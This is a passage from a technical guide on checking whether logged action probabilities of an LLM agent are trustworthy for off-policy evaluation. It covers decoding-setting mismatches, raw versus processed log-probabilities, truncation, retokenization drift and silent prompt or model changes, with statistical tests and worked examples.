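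The causes of the gaps apply to any log from similar software, and their sizes are a rough guide. But these studies mostly used mathematical problems, and an agent's context may hold pages of tool output that look nothing like those problems. This is another reason to measure the noise on the log itself.

Evidence that mismatch ruins training applies less well to finished logs. In one VeXact comparison, with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 in the vLLM run but reached 0.753 in the exact run. Small errors can compound during training because each update changes the model that generates the next batch. A finished log has no such feedback, so only the error in the importance weights matters.

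### Telling a bad record from a bad recomputation

If the gap exceeds the tolerance, either calculation could be wrong. The reviewer can usually find out which by running the average-weight test with the recomputed policy as the target. If the record is correct and support is full, the expected average weight is 1 for any target policy, so it is 1 even if the recomputation is wrong because of rounding, the wrong checkpoint or the wrong temperature.

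Now suppose the record is wrong and the recomputation is right, so that $m$ equals the executed propensity $q$. The expected average weight in a given context is then

$$\sum_a \frac{q(a)^2}{p(a)} = 1 + \sum_a \frac{\big(q(a)-p(a)\big)^2}{p(a)} .$$

The last sum is the chi-squared divergence of the executed propensities from the recorded ones, which is positive whenever they differ. In the customer-service log, the average is 0.814 × 1.16 + 0.136 × 0.68 + 0.050 × 0.50 = 1.06. Detecting this shift at three standard errors takes about 140 records (9 divided by the divergence), slightly fewer than for any of the earlier test targets.

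The reviewer can also average the inverse ratio, $p/m$, and the result should be 1 if the recomputation is right. The table shows both averages for the running example, assuming the record was always calculated at temperature 1.

| Case | Average of $m/p$ | Average of $p/m$ | Signed mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sampled at 1, reviewer recomputed at 0.7 | 1 | 1.09 | −0.040 |
| Agent sampled at 0.7, reviewer recomputed at 0.7 | 1.06 | 1 | 0.035 |
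| Agent sampled at 0.7, reviewer recomputed at 1.4 | 0.94 | 1.09 | −0.072 |

In the first case only the recomputation is wrong, in the second only the record, and in the third both. The expected gap is zero or negative if the record is correct, and zero or positive if the recomputation is correct, because on average the sampling policy gives its own choices higher log-probabilities than any other policy does. A clearly positive mean gap is therefore evidence against the record. This test is weaker than the one based on the average weight. In 1,000 records of the running example, the mean gap is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, while the average weight is about 8 standard errors from 1.

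Some monitoring software already reports what this test needs. Since K3 averages $\rho - 1 - \delta$ and K1 averages $-\delta$, K3 minus K1 equals the average weight minus 1. In the faulty log, K3 is 0.028 and K1 is −0.035, so the difference is 0.063. The subtraction is valid only if the software calculated both from the same unclipped ratios. A reported average weight also works, provided it was calculated before any capping and with verl's optional batch normalization off.

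For free text, the reviewer should again average token ratios. With 500,000 tokens, the test can detect a chi-squared divergence of about 0.00002 per token. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to check because a few rare tokens can account for much of the average.

Both averages assume that each set of probabilities sums to one over the tokens the engine could draw. If the engine discarded the least likely tokens, which held 5% of the probability, and the recomputation keeps them, every ratio and the average will be 0.95 even though the record is correct. A log that overstates every probability by 1% gives an average of 0.99 instead of a value above 1. Before interpreting an average below 1, the reviewer should check that the recomputation uses the engine's cut-offs and that the recorded probabilities sum to one.

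### When both calculations share an omission

The general formula for the expected average weight, assuming that all three sets of probabilities sum to one over the same actions, is

$$1 + \sum_a \frac{\big(q(a)-p(a)\big)\big(m(a)-p(a)\big)}{p(a)} .$$

If the recomputation repeats the error in the record, then $m = p$, and the sum and every gap statistic are zero however far $q$ is from $p$. In the running example, this happens if the reviewer copies the temperature from the logging code.

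This can be misleading. In one VeXact experiment, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps of training on text generated by vLLM. K1 and K3 barely moved, because both sets of probabilities they compared came from the training program rather than from vLLM. In a second run, the developers used vLLM's recorded probabilities as one of the two sets, and both estimates rose noticeably.

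The recomputation is more independent if the reviewer takes the decoding settings from the engine's startup configuration and the individual requests, and doesn't reuse any of the original logging code. Even then, the saved model can't reproduce the effect of a filter applied to its output, so the reviewer still has to compare the recorded propensities with counts of the final actions.

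## Finding a temperature or decoding error

If the recomputed and recorded probabilities differ by more than numerical noise, or the action counts don't match the record, a decoding setting may be the cause. An engine adjusts the model's scores in several steps before it draws a token, and the log-probability it returns may be computed before or after those steps. Only the value computed after the last step gives the token's propensity.

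### From scores to a draw

A language model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, called a logit. With no adjustments, the engine would turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

vLLM's sampling code adjusts the scores in the order below. The *Sampling Parameters* page in the documentation for SGLang, another program that runs language models, defines the same main settings. In the table, $c_i$ is the number of times token $i$ has already appeared in the output.

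| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Masks | Set $z_i$ to $-\infty$ for forbidden tokens |
| Logit bias | Add a constant $b_i$ to the scores of chosen tokens |
| Repetition penalty $r$ | For tokens that have already appeared, divide positive scores by $r$ and multiply negative scores by $r$ |
| Frequency penalty $f$ and presence penalty $g$ | Subtract $f c_i$, and subtract $g$ if $c_i > 0$ |
| Temperature $T$ | Divide every score by $T$ |
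| Min-p | Remove tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the highest one |
| Top-k | Keep only the $k$ most likely tokens |
| Top-p | Keep the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds the threshold |

The engine then rescales the surviving probabilities to sum to one and draws a token. If $z'_i$ is the score after masks, bias and penalties, and $S$ is the set of survivors, the executed propensity is

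$$q_i = \frac{e^{z'_i/T}}{\sum_{j\in S} e^{z'_j/T}} \quad \text{for } i \in S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Modular's *TopKTopPMaskedProbsKernel* documents the same calculation for a third engine.

The order in which an engine applies temperature and top-p can change the action probabilities. Suppose each action of the customer-service agent is a single token, and at a temperature of 1 the agent answers with probability 0.7, looks something up with probability 0.2 and takes a third action with probability 0.1. With a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, vLLM applies the temperature first, which raises the probability of answering to 0.814. Because this exceeds 0.8, top-p removes the other two actions and the agent always answers. An engine that applied top-p first would keep both answering and looking up, with final probabilities of 0.857 and 0.143.

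Masks matter for agents because developers often force tool calls to follow a fixed format, such as a JSON schema. If the format permits only one next token, that token's executed propensity is 1, even if the model gave it a probability of 0.6.

A reviewer who has the full set of unadjusted log-probabilities can reproduce every step except the repetition penalty, which requires the original scores. Adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change the probabilities, but it does change the penalty's effect.

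### Raw and processed log-probabilities

The current vLLM user guide lists four modes for the values vLLM returns. The default, raw_logprobs, gives log-probabilities from the model's scores before any adjustments. The processed_logprobs mode gives them after all adjustments, including temperature, top-k and top-p. The other two modes, raw_logits and processed_logits, return scores instead of log-probabilities.

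An operator who keeps vLLM's default, sets the temperature to 0.7 and stores the log-probabilities the engine returns will reproduce the fault in the running example. The default is harmless only if the temperature is 1 and no other setting changes the probabilities.

SGLang, by contrast, returns "post-sampling values" by default. Its *Environment Variables* lists a switch that instead returns the original log-probabilities from before the temperature step. The entry does not specify whether the default values also account for top-k and top-p.

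| Engine and mode | Point at which it reads the log-probability |
|---|---|
| vLLM, raw_logprobs (default) | Before every adjustment |
| vLLM, processed_logprobs | After every adjustment |
| vLLM V0, the engine's earlier generation | After penalties and temperature |
| SGLang, default | After temperature |
| SGLang, SGLANG_RETURN_ORIGINAL_LOGPROB on | Before temperature |

An upgrade during logging can change what the propensity column means without changing its name. In older logs, even the mode name does not reliably identify which values were recorded. A change to vLLM made the processed modes return the final values, after temperature, top-k and top-p, so a log from before that change may hold values from an earlier step.

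Greedy decoding is an exception even in the processed mode. When the temperature is below 0.00001, vLLM takes the highest-scoring token, so the executed propensity is 1. The code still returns the model's probability for that token, which would be 0.7 for answering. In a log that mixes greedy and random requests, the reviewer should identify the greedy rows by their temperature setting.

The reviewer can't read the sampling code of a hosted service, but a short experiment shows what the service returns:

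1. Send the same prompt at temperatures of 1 and 0.5, and request the log-probabilities of several alternatives for the first token. Later tokens are no use, because they depend on the first one.
2. Take two alternatives and subtract one log-probability from the other. If the difference is the same at both temperatures, the service returns values from before the temperature step. If the difference doubles, the values include the temperature.
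3. Repeat the request with a very low top-p. If the returned values include truncation, the excluded tokens will disappear or have a probability of zero, and the others will rise.

The same experiment would settle the open question about SGLang. A provider can change its service without notice, so the operator should repeat the experiment during logging and store the results with the log.

### Settings that nobody chose

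The settings in a request may not be the ones the engine applied. By default, SGLang fills in missing settings from generation_config.json, a file that comes with the model. Modular similarly uses the user's values first, then those in the model's file, then the engine's own defaults. A request that mentions only temperature can therefore run with a top-k that appears nowhere in the agent's code.

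In a case reported to vLLM (2025), raising the temperature had no effect on Qwen2.5-VL. A developer traced this to the model's configuration file, which set top-p to 0.001 and top-k to 1, so the engine could draw only the most likely token. At the time, vLLM had begun to apply such files by default, but only for online serving. A reviewer who reloaded the model offline could have seen random sampling and wrongly concluded that the logged outputs were sampled randomly too.

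With a top-k of 1, the customer-service agent would always answer, but vLLM's default log-probabilities would still give answering a probability of 0.7. The log should therefore store the settings after the engine has merged all the defaults. Operators can also make the server ignore the model's generation config file by starting it with "--generation-config vllm" in vLLM or "--sampling-defaults openai" in SGLang.

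### Recovering the temperature from the slope

Changing the temperature from 1 to $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} .$$

At a temperature of 0.7 the powers of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are 0.601, 0.100 and 0.037. They sum to 0.738, and dividing by that sum gives 0.814, 0.136 and 0.050. The sum cancels when one probability is divided by another, so the log-odds between any two tokens change by a constant factor:

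$$\log\frac{q_i}{q_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} .$$

| Pair | Recorded log-odds | Executed log-odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and look up | 1.25 | 1.79 | 1.43 |
| Answer and escalate | 1.95 | 2.78 | 1.43 |
| Look up and escalate | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.43 |

If the policy sampled at temperature 0.7 but the log recorded propensities calculated at temperature 1, plotting the executed log-odds against the recorded ones gives a straight line through the origin with a slope of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. In general, the slope is the recorded temperature divided by the executed one. A logit bias instead shifts the log-odds of every pair that contains the affected token by the same amount and leaves the slope among the other tokens unchanged.

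The customer-service agent has the same propensities for every request, so the reviewer can estimate the executed log-odds from action counts. When propensities vary between contexts, the reviewer can fit the slope $\beta$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the logged draws most probable:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_t \log \frac{p_t(a_t)^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_t(j)^{\beta}} .$$

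Here $p_t(j)$ is the recorded probability of token $j$ at position $t$, and $a_t$ is the token the engine drew. With 1,000 records of the running example, the estimate would be about 1.43 with a standard error of 0.055, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.70 ± 0.03.

The fit has to use single tokens because the engine rescales the probabilities at every position, and the sum it divides by depends on the text so far. The log-odds between two whole outputs therefore don't change by a constant factor, so a slope fitted to multi-token actions can be wrong.

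The reviewer can also compare the recorded probabilities of the alternatives with ones recomputed at a temperature of 1. The slope of this comparison shows the temperature already included in the recorded values. In the running example this slope is 1, so the record holds raw values. Only the slope fitted to the draws shows the temperature at which the engine sampled.

### The surprisal check

A simpler test needs no fitting. The surprisal of a token is $-\log p$, which is high for unlikely tokens. If the engine draws tokens with probability $q$, the average surprisal is

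$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[-\log p(a)\big] = -\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) .$$

When $q = p$, the right side is the entropy of the recorded distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$. The reviewer therefore compares the average surprisal of the drawn tokens with the average entropy of the recorded distributions at the same positions.

In the running example, the surprisals of answering, looking up and escalating are 0.357, 1.609 and 2.303. Their average is 0.802 when weighted by the recorded propensities, which is the entropy, and 0.625 when weighted by the executed ones. The agent therefore drew likely actions more often than the recorded propensities imply, as it would at a lower temperature. An average surprisal above the entropy would suggest a higher temperature.

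If the record is correct, the surprisal of a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.70, so the gap of 0.177 reaches three standard errors at about 140 records. This matches the best average-weight test for this fault, and the reviewer doesn't have to choose a target policy. The surprisal check is closely related to the slope, because the gap is the derivative of the average log-likelihood above at $\beta = 1$, and its sign depends on the direction of the error. Dividing the gap by the variance of the surprisal, 0.494, gives a first estimate of how far the slope is from 1. Here the result is 0.36, so the estimated temperature is 1/1.36, or 0.74.

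For free text, the reviewer averages over all output tokens. With distributions like the one in the example, detecting a temperature of 0.99 recorded as 1 would take about 180,000 tokens. Real text would probably take more, since many of its tokens are almost certain at any moderate temperature and so provide little evidence of the error.

Computing the entropy requires the probability of every token, which few logs contain. vLLM returns only the number of alternatives the caller requests, and the forum answer *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?* suggests filling in a low log probability such as −100 for a token outside the list. Those placeholders would make the entropy too low. If the listed tokens hold 98% of the probability and the rest is spread over 100,000 others, the entropy can be too low by as much as 0.31.

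The reviewer can avoid the problem by treating all unlisted tokens as one outcome, "other", with a probability of one minus the listed total. The surprisal and the entropy are then both computed over the same shorter list of outcomes, and their averages are still equal if the record is correct. The list of tokens must not depend on which token the engine drew. vLLM adds the drawn token to the list when it isn't among the most likely ones, so the reviewer should move that extra entry into "other".

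The check misses errors that leave the average surprisal unchanged, such as a shift of probability from one action to another with the same recorded propensity. It can also miss a fault in which half the servers sampled at too high a temperature and the other half at too low a temperature.

### Truncation

Suppose the temperature is 1 but top-k is 2, so the engine never draws escalation. The two remaining tokens have a total probability, or kept mass, of 0.9. Dividing their raw probabilities by 0.9 gives executed propensities of 0.778 for answering and 0.222 for looking up. If the log records the raw values, 0.7 and 0.2, the logged propensities are 10% too low and the importance weights for those actions are 11% too high.

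This error compounds over a long output. If the kept mass has a geometric mean of 0.99 across the tokens of a 500-token output, the output's recorded probability is $0.99^{500}$, or about 1/152, of its executed probability, and its importance weight is about 152 times too large. When top-p is the only truncation, a top-p of 0.99 keeps at least 0.99 of the mass at each token, so 152 is the worst-case factor for an output of this length. For a top-p of 0.999, the worst-case factor is 1.65.

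Capping the weights can hide the error. Yingru Li gives 2 to 10 as typical caps on the weights of whole outputs in training. With a cap of 10 and weights 152 times too large, every output whose true weight is above 0.07 gets a weight of 10.

When both policies truncate, leaving truncation out of both sets of probabilities produces two errors that cancel completely only if the products of the kept masses are equal. For example, if the kept mass averages 0.99 for the behavior policy and 0.985 for the target policy over the same 500 tokens, the raw ratio is too small by a factor of about 13.

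Truncation and a temperature error can look alike in the surprisal check. With escalation cut off, the average surprisal is 0.635, close to the 0.625 from the temperature error. A slope fitted to all three actions would be 1.40, and a reviewer might wrongly conclude that the engine sampled at a temperature of 0.71. The log-odds between the remaining actions, answering and looking up, distinguish the two causes. Truncation leaves them at 1.25, whereas the lower temperature raises them to 1.79. The reviewer should therefore look for missing tokens before fitting a temperature.

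To check the stated top-p, the reviewer recomputes the distribution at each position with the logged temperature and adds up the probabilities of all tokens ranked above the logged one to get a total, $u$. With a top-p of 0.9, the engine can draw a token only if its $u$ is at most 0.9. If a logged token has a $u$ of 0.97, either the stated top-p or the recomputed distribution is wrong. If many logged tokens have a $u$ between 0.9 and 0.95 and none has a higher $u$, that suggests the real top-p was 0.95.

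Top-k can be checked in a similar way, using the rank of the logged token, which vLLM returns with the log-probabilities. If the stated top-k is 20, a token ranked 35th contradicts it. The rank has to come from the scores after bias and penalties, since these can change a token's rank, although temperature can't.

The opposite fault is a cut-off that is missing from the log. Suppose the log lists no truncation, and the tokens beyond $u = 0.95$ hold 2% of the probability at a typical position. About 10 of every 500 tokens should then come from that region. The chance of seeing none in 500 is $0.98^{500}$, or about 1 in 24,000, so a single long output can reveal the cut-off.

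### A sampling fault in production

Even when the settings are right, the engine can fail to apply them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a fault in the service that runs Claude. On servers with Google's TPU chips, the code that selected the most likely tokens sometimes dropped the most probable one.

In December 2024, Anthropic first saw that the most probable token could vanish from the candidates in requests with a temperature of zero. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so operations that should have agreed on the most probable token did not. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the cause, and removing the workaround exposed a second bug.

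The second bug was in approximate top-k, a faster method that can make mistakes among the least likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on, also changed the behavior. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to two other models. The company rolled back the code in September and switched to exact top-k.

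The postmortem covers response quality and doesn't discuss logged probabilities, but the fault probably affects their accuracy too. If the engine reads the log-probability before top-k, a faulty request from the customer-service agent is still logged with values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, even though the agent actually chooses between looking up and escalating with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A reviewer who recomputes the probabilities on a healthy machine will get the logged values and find nothing wrong.

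Checks based on the draws can find the fault, especially among tokens that should be almost certain. Across 20,000 positions where the most likely token has a recorded probability of 0.999, the engine should draw some other token about 20 times. If the fault drops the top token in 1% of draws, that count rises to about 220. The reviewer should run this count separately for each hardware type and software version, because a fault on a few servers may be too diluted to show up in the whole log.

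Another bug in the same postmortem would probably leave the opposite pattern. A misconfiguration on TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, such as Thai characters in an English answer. If the engine sampled from those corrupted probabilities and also recorded them, the log correctly describes the malfunctioning behavior policy, and the recomputed probabilities are wrong for that policy.

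### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal below entropy, slope above 1 for every pair of tokens | Engine sampled at a lower temperature than the record assumes | Compare the fitted slope with the temperature setting, and check for raw log-probabilities |
| Average surprisal above entropy, slope below 1 | Engine sampled at a higher temperature | As above |
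| Slope of 1 among common tokens, but unlikely tokens never occur | Top-k, top-p or min-p missing from the record | Find the highest rank and the highest $u$ in the log |
| Tokens well beyond the stated cut-off | Engine did not apply the stated truncation | Read the merged settings from the server |
| One token's log-odds shifted by a constant in every context | Logit bias | Search the requests for a bias on that token |
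| Gaps only at tokens that have appeared before | Repetition, frequency or presence penalty | Check whether the gap grows with the number of appearances |
| Always the most likely token, with recorded probabilities below 1 | Greedy decoding, or a top-k of 1 from the model's file | Check the temperature and the model's generation_config.json |
| Gaps that begin on a particular date | Engine upgrade or new log-probability mode | Compare the software versions before and after |
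| Near-certain tokens fail to appear too often, on some servers only | Fault in the sampling code | Count these failures by hardware and version |

Several faults can occur together, and a log of raw values usually omits both temperature and truncation. To confirm a diagnosis, the reviewer can recompute the distributions with the corrected settings and repeat the surprisal check on rows that were not used to find the fault. In the running example, the average surprisal and the entropy should then both be about 0.590 at a temperature of 0.7.

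## Finding a changed system prompt, template or token sequence

Even with the right decoding settings, a recomputation gives the wrong probabilities if it starts from the wrong prompt. A language model's probability for a token depends on every token before it, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the markers that the chat template adds. The same model with a different token sequence before its output is a different policy, so a probability computed under another prompt is that other policy's propensity. Similarly, *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires training data to preserve the prompt under which the model sampled each action.

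### One log, two prompts

Suppose the customer-service agent samples at a temperature of 1. Halfway through a log of 10,000 requests, the operator adds a line to the system prompt that tells the agent to escalate only when the customer asks for a person.

| | Answer | Look up | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| New prompt | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The log mixes two behavior policies, but it is still usable if each row stores its executed propensity. The first half has 500 escalations with a weight of 10, and the second half has 200 with a weight of 25. If 4% of the escalations in each half fail, the estimate for "always escalate" is (20 × 10 + 8 × 25) / 10,000, which is the correct 4%.

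If someone instead filled in the propensities later, assuming the old prompt throughout, they are correct for rows before the change but wrong for every row after it. The 8 later failures get a weight of 10 rather than 25, and the estimate falls to 2.8%.

*Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) proves that the ordinary estimator is unbiased for a mixture of behavior policies if each one can choose every action the target policy can choose. It also describes a balanced estimator, which divides by the average of the policies' propensities for the logged action, weighted by each policy's share of the rows. Here that average is 0.07 for every escalation, and the estimate is again 4%, with about 18% less variance.

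The balanced estimator requires each action to have a nonzero probability under only one of the policies. If the new prompt ruled out escalation, the ordinary estimator would give 2%, while the balanced one would divide by 0.05 and give 4%. But the reviewer must rescore the log to get every logged action's probability under both prompts. The balanced estimator also assumes that the mix of requests was the same before and after the change.

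Even when a mixture of behavior policies is recorded correctly, using all of its records can give a worse estimate than using only some of them. In a toy example from the same paper, one behavior policy resembles the target policy and the other differs sharply from it. With one record from each, the ordinary estimator has a variance of 64.27 and the balanced estimator has a variance of 12.43. Dropping the record from the dissimilar policy reduces the variance to 4.27, and weighting the two records optimally reduces it to 4.19.

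### How the prompt or the model can change

An operator may not know that its system prompt has changed. VentureBeat quoted xAI as saying that someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt of its Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, bypassing the code review for prompt changes. The new prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A reviewer who recomputed probabilities from the last approved prompt would have used the wrong prompt for every reply between the change and its reversal.

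Some prompts change by design. If the template inserts today's date, rendering it again a month later gives a different prompt for every row. Customer data that changes, such as an account balance, causes the same problem. An agent whose prompt contains the date is still a single policy, because the date is part of the context, but the reviewer has to render each prompt with the date on which the agent acted.

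Tool descriptions are often in a separate file from the system prompt, so checking only the system prompt will miss an edit to them. Changing the escalation tool's description could reduce escalations, just as the added line did.

Chat templates vary between programs. Microsoft warns that the same request can reach the model as substantially different tokens in different frameworks. According to vLLM, one Llama model can work with several templates. A template can also alter earlier turns. In an example from NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a guide for training on agent conversations, a model writes a tool call on one line. The server converts it to a structured object, and the template later turns the object back into text with line breaks the model never produced.

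Coding agents can also summarize or cut earlier steps, and templates can remove the model's reasoning from previous turns, as NVIDIA describes. Recomputing propensities from the full transcript would then give the model text that it didn't have when it acted. In He and colleagues' coding-agent training, only 36% of runs formed a single continuous token sequence. The rest split into several because of shortened histories, subagents with their own conversations, or changes in tokenization.

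The model can also change while the prompt stays the same. Providers may alter a hosted model for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons, often without notice, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one that customers receive. A constant model name in the log is therefore weak evidence that the model stayed the same.

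Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model) every hour for more than four months. They found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. At those rates, a three-month log has a 42% chance of spanning at least one change at Fireworks and an 18% chance at Chutes. Their test doesn't identify the cause, which could be new software or hardware rather than new weights.

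If the service returned the executed log-probability with each call, a silent update leaves the record correct and only adds another behavior policy to the mixture. If someone computed the propensities later, an update between the call and the computation makes them wrong, and the provider may no longer serve the old model needed to recompute them.

### The same text as different tokens

Tokenizing logged text again can produce different tokens from the ones the model sampled, even for common words. Dong and Qin (2026) point out in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* that the vocabulary of the Qwen2.5 models has a single token for "The" but also has tokens for "T" and "he". A model can sample "T" and then "he", but if the logging code stores only the text and tokenizes it again, it gets the single token "The". *T1* (2026), which describes a training system for agents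 that work in a terminal, calls this mismatch "token drift".

Suppose the two policies have these invented probabilities for the first word of an answer:

| | Behavior policy | Target policy |
|---|---|---|
| "The" as one token | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| "T", then "he" | 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001 | 0.001 |

When the agent samples "T" and "he", the correct weight for that token sequence is 0.001/0.001, or 1. If the log holds the engine's probability of 0.001 but the analyst retokenizes the text before scoring it with the target policy, the numerator becomes 0.250 and the weight becomes 250.

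Only one answer in 1,000 starts with the split form, but these answers add 0.001 × 250 = 0.25 to the average weight. Answers that start with the ordinary token also add 0.3 × 0.250/0.300 = 0.25. The analyst therefore counts the target policy's answers that begin with "The" about twice. A log of a few hundred rows would probably contain no split forms and so would not reveal the problem.

Retokenizing the text for both policies causes a much smaller error here. Every answer starting with "The" then gets a weight of 0.83, and together these answers add 0.2508 to the average instead of the correct 0.251. The main danger is using one token sequence in the numerator and another in the denominator.

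Counting tokens reveals a change that merges two tokens into one, because the log then has two log-probabilities for one token. It doesn't reveal a change that leaves the count the same. In a 2025 account by vLLM and the team behind Agent Lightning, a model produces "H" and "AVING", but the tokenizer later returns "HAV" and "ING". The tokens after the word are also affected, because the model now conditions on a different sequence. For this reason, according to the account, token-level importance sampling can't correct the drift. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM has been able to return the original token IDs through the return_token_ids option.

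Dong and Qin measured how often the drift occurs by decoding and re-encoding outputs from four models. It affected up to 5.2% of outputs and up to 0.08% of tokens. In the "The" example, the log-probability gap is log(0.3/0.001), or 5.7. If 0.08% of tokens had gaps that large, the mean absolute gap would rise by only 0.005, so a reviewer who looks only at the mean could miss these gaps.

The same study tested how deliberately splitting tokens affects training. In a small model learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 changed the training update about half as much as using a different batch of data did. This is some evidence that models treat split and original tokens differently, but it doesn't measure how far the token probabilities moved, and the split rate was far higher than the drift found in ordinary outputs. To find out how much a template or tokenization change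 matters for a particular log, the reviewer has to score a sample of it with and without the change.

When an agent makes several calls, the same text can be tokenized differently from one call to the next. Suppose the agent samples "h" and "aving" in its first call, and the scaffold sends the conversation back as text. In the second call, the model reads "hav" and "ing". The correct action for the first call is still the original pair of tokens, but the correct context for the second call is the new pair.

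He and colleagues warn against joining the calls into one sequence with the original tokens throughout, as some training frameworks do, because the second action then follows a prompt that the model never received. Other systems, including *ProRL Agent* (2026) and servers with NVIDIA's fix, do send the original tokens back to the model, so the joined sequence is correct for them. The logged prompt tokens of the second call show which case applies.

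### Finding when the change happened

If the log contains prompt hashes, the reviewer should start with them. A hash of the whole prompt differs for every request, so the log also needs a hash of the fixed part, which covers the system prompt, tool descriptions and template. The change occurred when a new value of this second hash first appears. If the fixed part includes the date, the reviewer should replace it with a placeholder before hashing, or the hash will change every day.

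If the log contains the prompt's token identifiers, the reviewer can render the prompt again from the stored messages and find the first token that differs from the log. A difference in the tool list suggests an edited tool description, and one at the boundary between two messages suggests a changed template. If the first difference is inside one of the agent's earlier outputs, the likely cause is retokenization or a rewritten tool call.

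Without either, the reviewer can recompute the probabilities under the assumed prompt and plot the mean gap by date and by position in the output. The following invented series shows the mean absolute log-probability gap per token, in thousandths.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 tokens | 11 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 31 | 29 | 32 | 28 |
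| Later tokens | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

The gap jumps on day 7, mostly at the start of the output. A new instruction could cause this if it mainly affects how the agent begins, since later tokens also depend on what the agent has already written. A model change would more likely affect the whole output.

The jump in the second row is less obvious, and a change-point test can show whether chance could explain it. With $n$ days and daily gaps $g_1,\dots,g_n$, the reviewer compares the average before and after every possible date and takes the largest scaled difference:

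$$C = \max_{1 \le k < n} \sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}}\;\left|\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i - \frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n} g_i\right| .$$

For the later tokens, the largest value of $C$ is 5.4, at $k = 6$, where the averages are 10.5 and 14. To judge it, the reviewer shuffles the days many times and repeats the whole search each time. Only orders that put the four highest days together at the beginning or the end give a value as large, and the chance of that is 2 in 210, or about 1%. Chauvin and colleagues use a similar permutation test to compare two given samples, but here the date is unknown.

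Shuffling whole days keeps related outputs together, but ten days can't provide very strong evidence. With enough data, the reviewer can shuffle whole hours instead. A jump in the gap can also come from a change in the requests, since numerical noise is larger where the model is uncertain. If a new product brings in unfamiliar questions, the gap may rise even if the prompt hasn't changed, so the reviewer should repeat the test within each type of request.

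Several overlapping changes can blur the jump. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in the spring of 2026:

| Change | Dates | Affected traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default |
| Bug that repeatedly removed earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
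| System-prompt line limiting the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Users of three models |

Together the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline in quality. Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in its own use or its evaluations, and it took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug. The prompt line had passed several weeks of testing, but a wider set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. The post doesn't discuss logged probabilities, but each of these changes could have altered them. A plot of all traffic might have shown only a vague drift, while a plot of sessions that had been idle for an hour would have isolated the bug. The reviewer should therefore also plot the gap by software version, model and session type.

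If the recorded and recomputed propensities both use the same wrong prompt, the gap plot won't show the error, so the reviewer should also run the change-point test on the daily average weight. In the customer-service log with filled-in propensities, the average weight for "always escalate" drops from 1 to 0.4 at the change. With 1,000 requests a day, this drop is about six standard errors on the first day.

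### Finding which prompt the agent used

Once the reviewer has a date, the next step is to collect candidate prompts from the code history, deployment records and template files. The reviewer recomputes a sample of outputs from before and after the change under each candidate. In the invented series, the results for the first 50 tokens might be:

| Candidate | Days 1–6 | Days 7–10 |
|---|---|---|
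| Old prompt | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| New prompt | 0.028 | 0.011 |
| New prompt with old tool descriptions | 0.033 | 0.019 |

The old prompt reduces the gap to the noise level before day 7, and the new one does so afterwards. The third candidate improves on the old prompt after the change but still leaves a gap, so the tool descriptions must have changed too.

A match between recomputed and recorded propensities shows which prompt produced the recorded numbers. If someone filled in those numbers later, the agent may have used a different prompt. The reviewer can check this by comparing the average log-probability of the logged actions under each candidate prompt, with the same decoding settings. In a large enough sample, the prompt that the agent used will give the highest average.

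In the second half of the customer-service log, the average log-probability of the logged actions is 0.025 higher under the new prompt than under the old one. That difference reaches three standard errors after about 520 requests.

| Prompt that matches the record after the change | Prompt that makes the logged actions most probable | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New | New | The recorded propensities changed with the prompt, and the log is a usable mixture |
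| Old | New | Someone computed the propensities under the old prompt |
| New | Old | The operator approved the new prompt, but it never reached the agent |
| None | Any | A missing candidate, a model update, retokenization or a decoding error |

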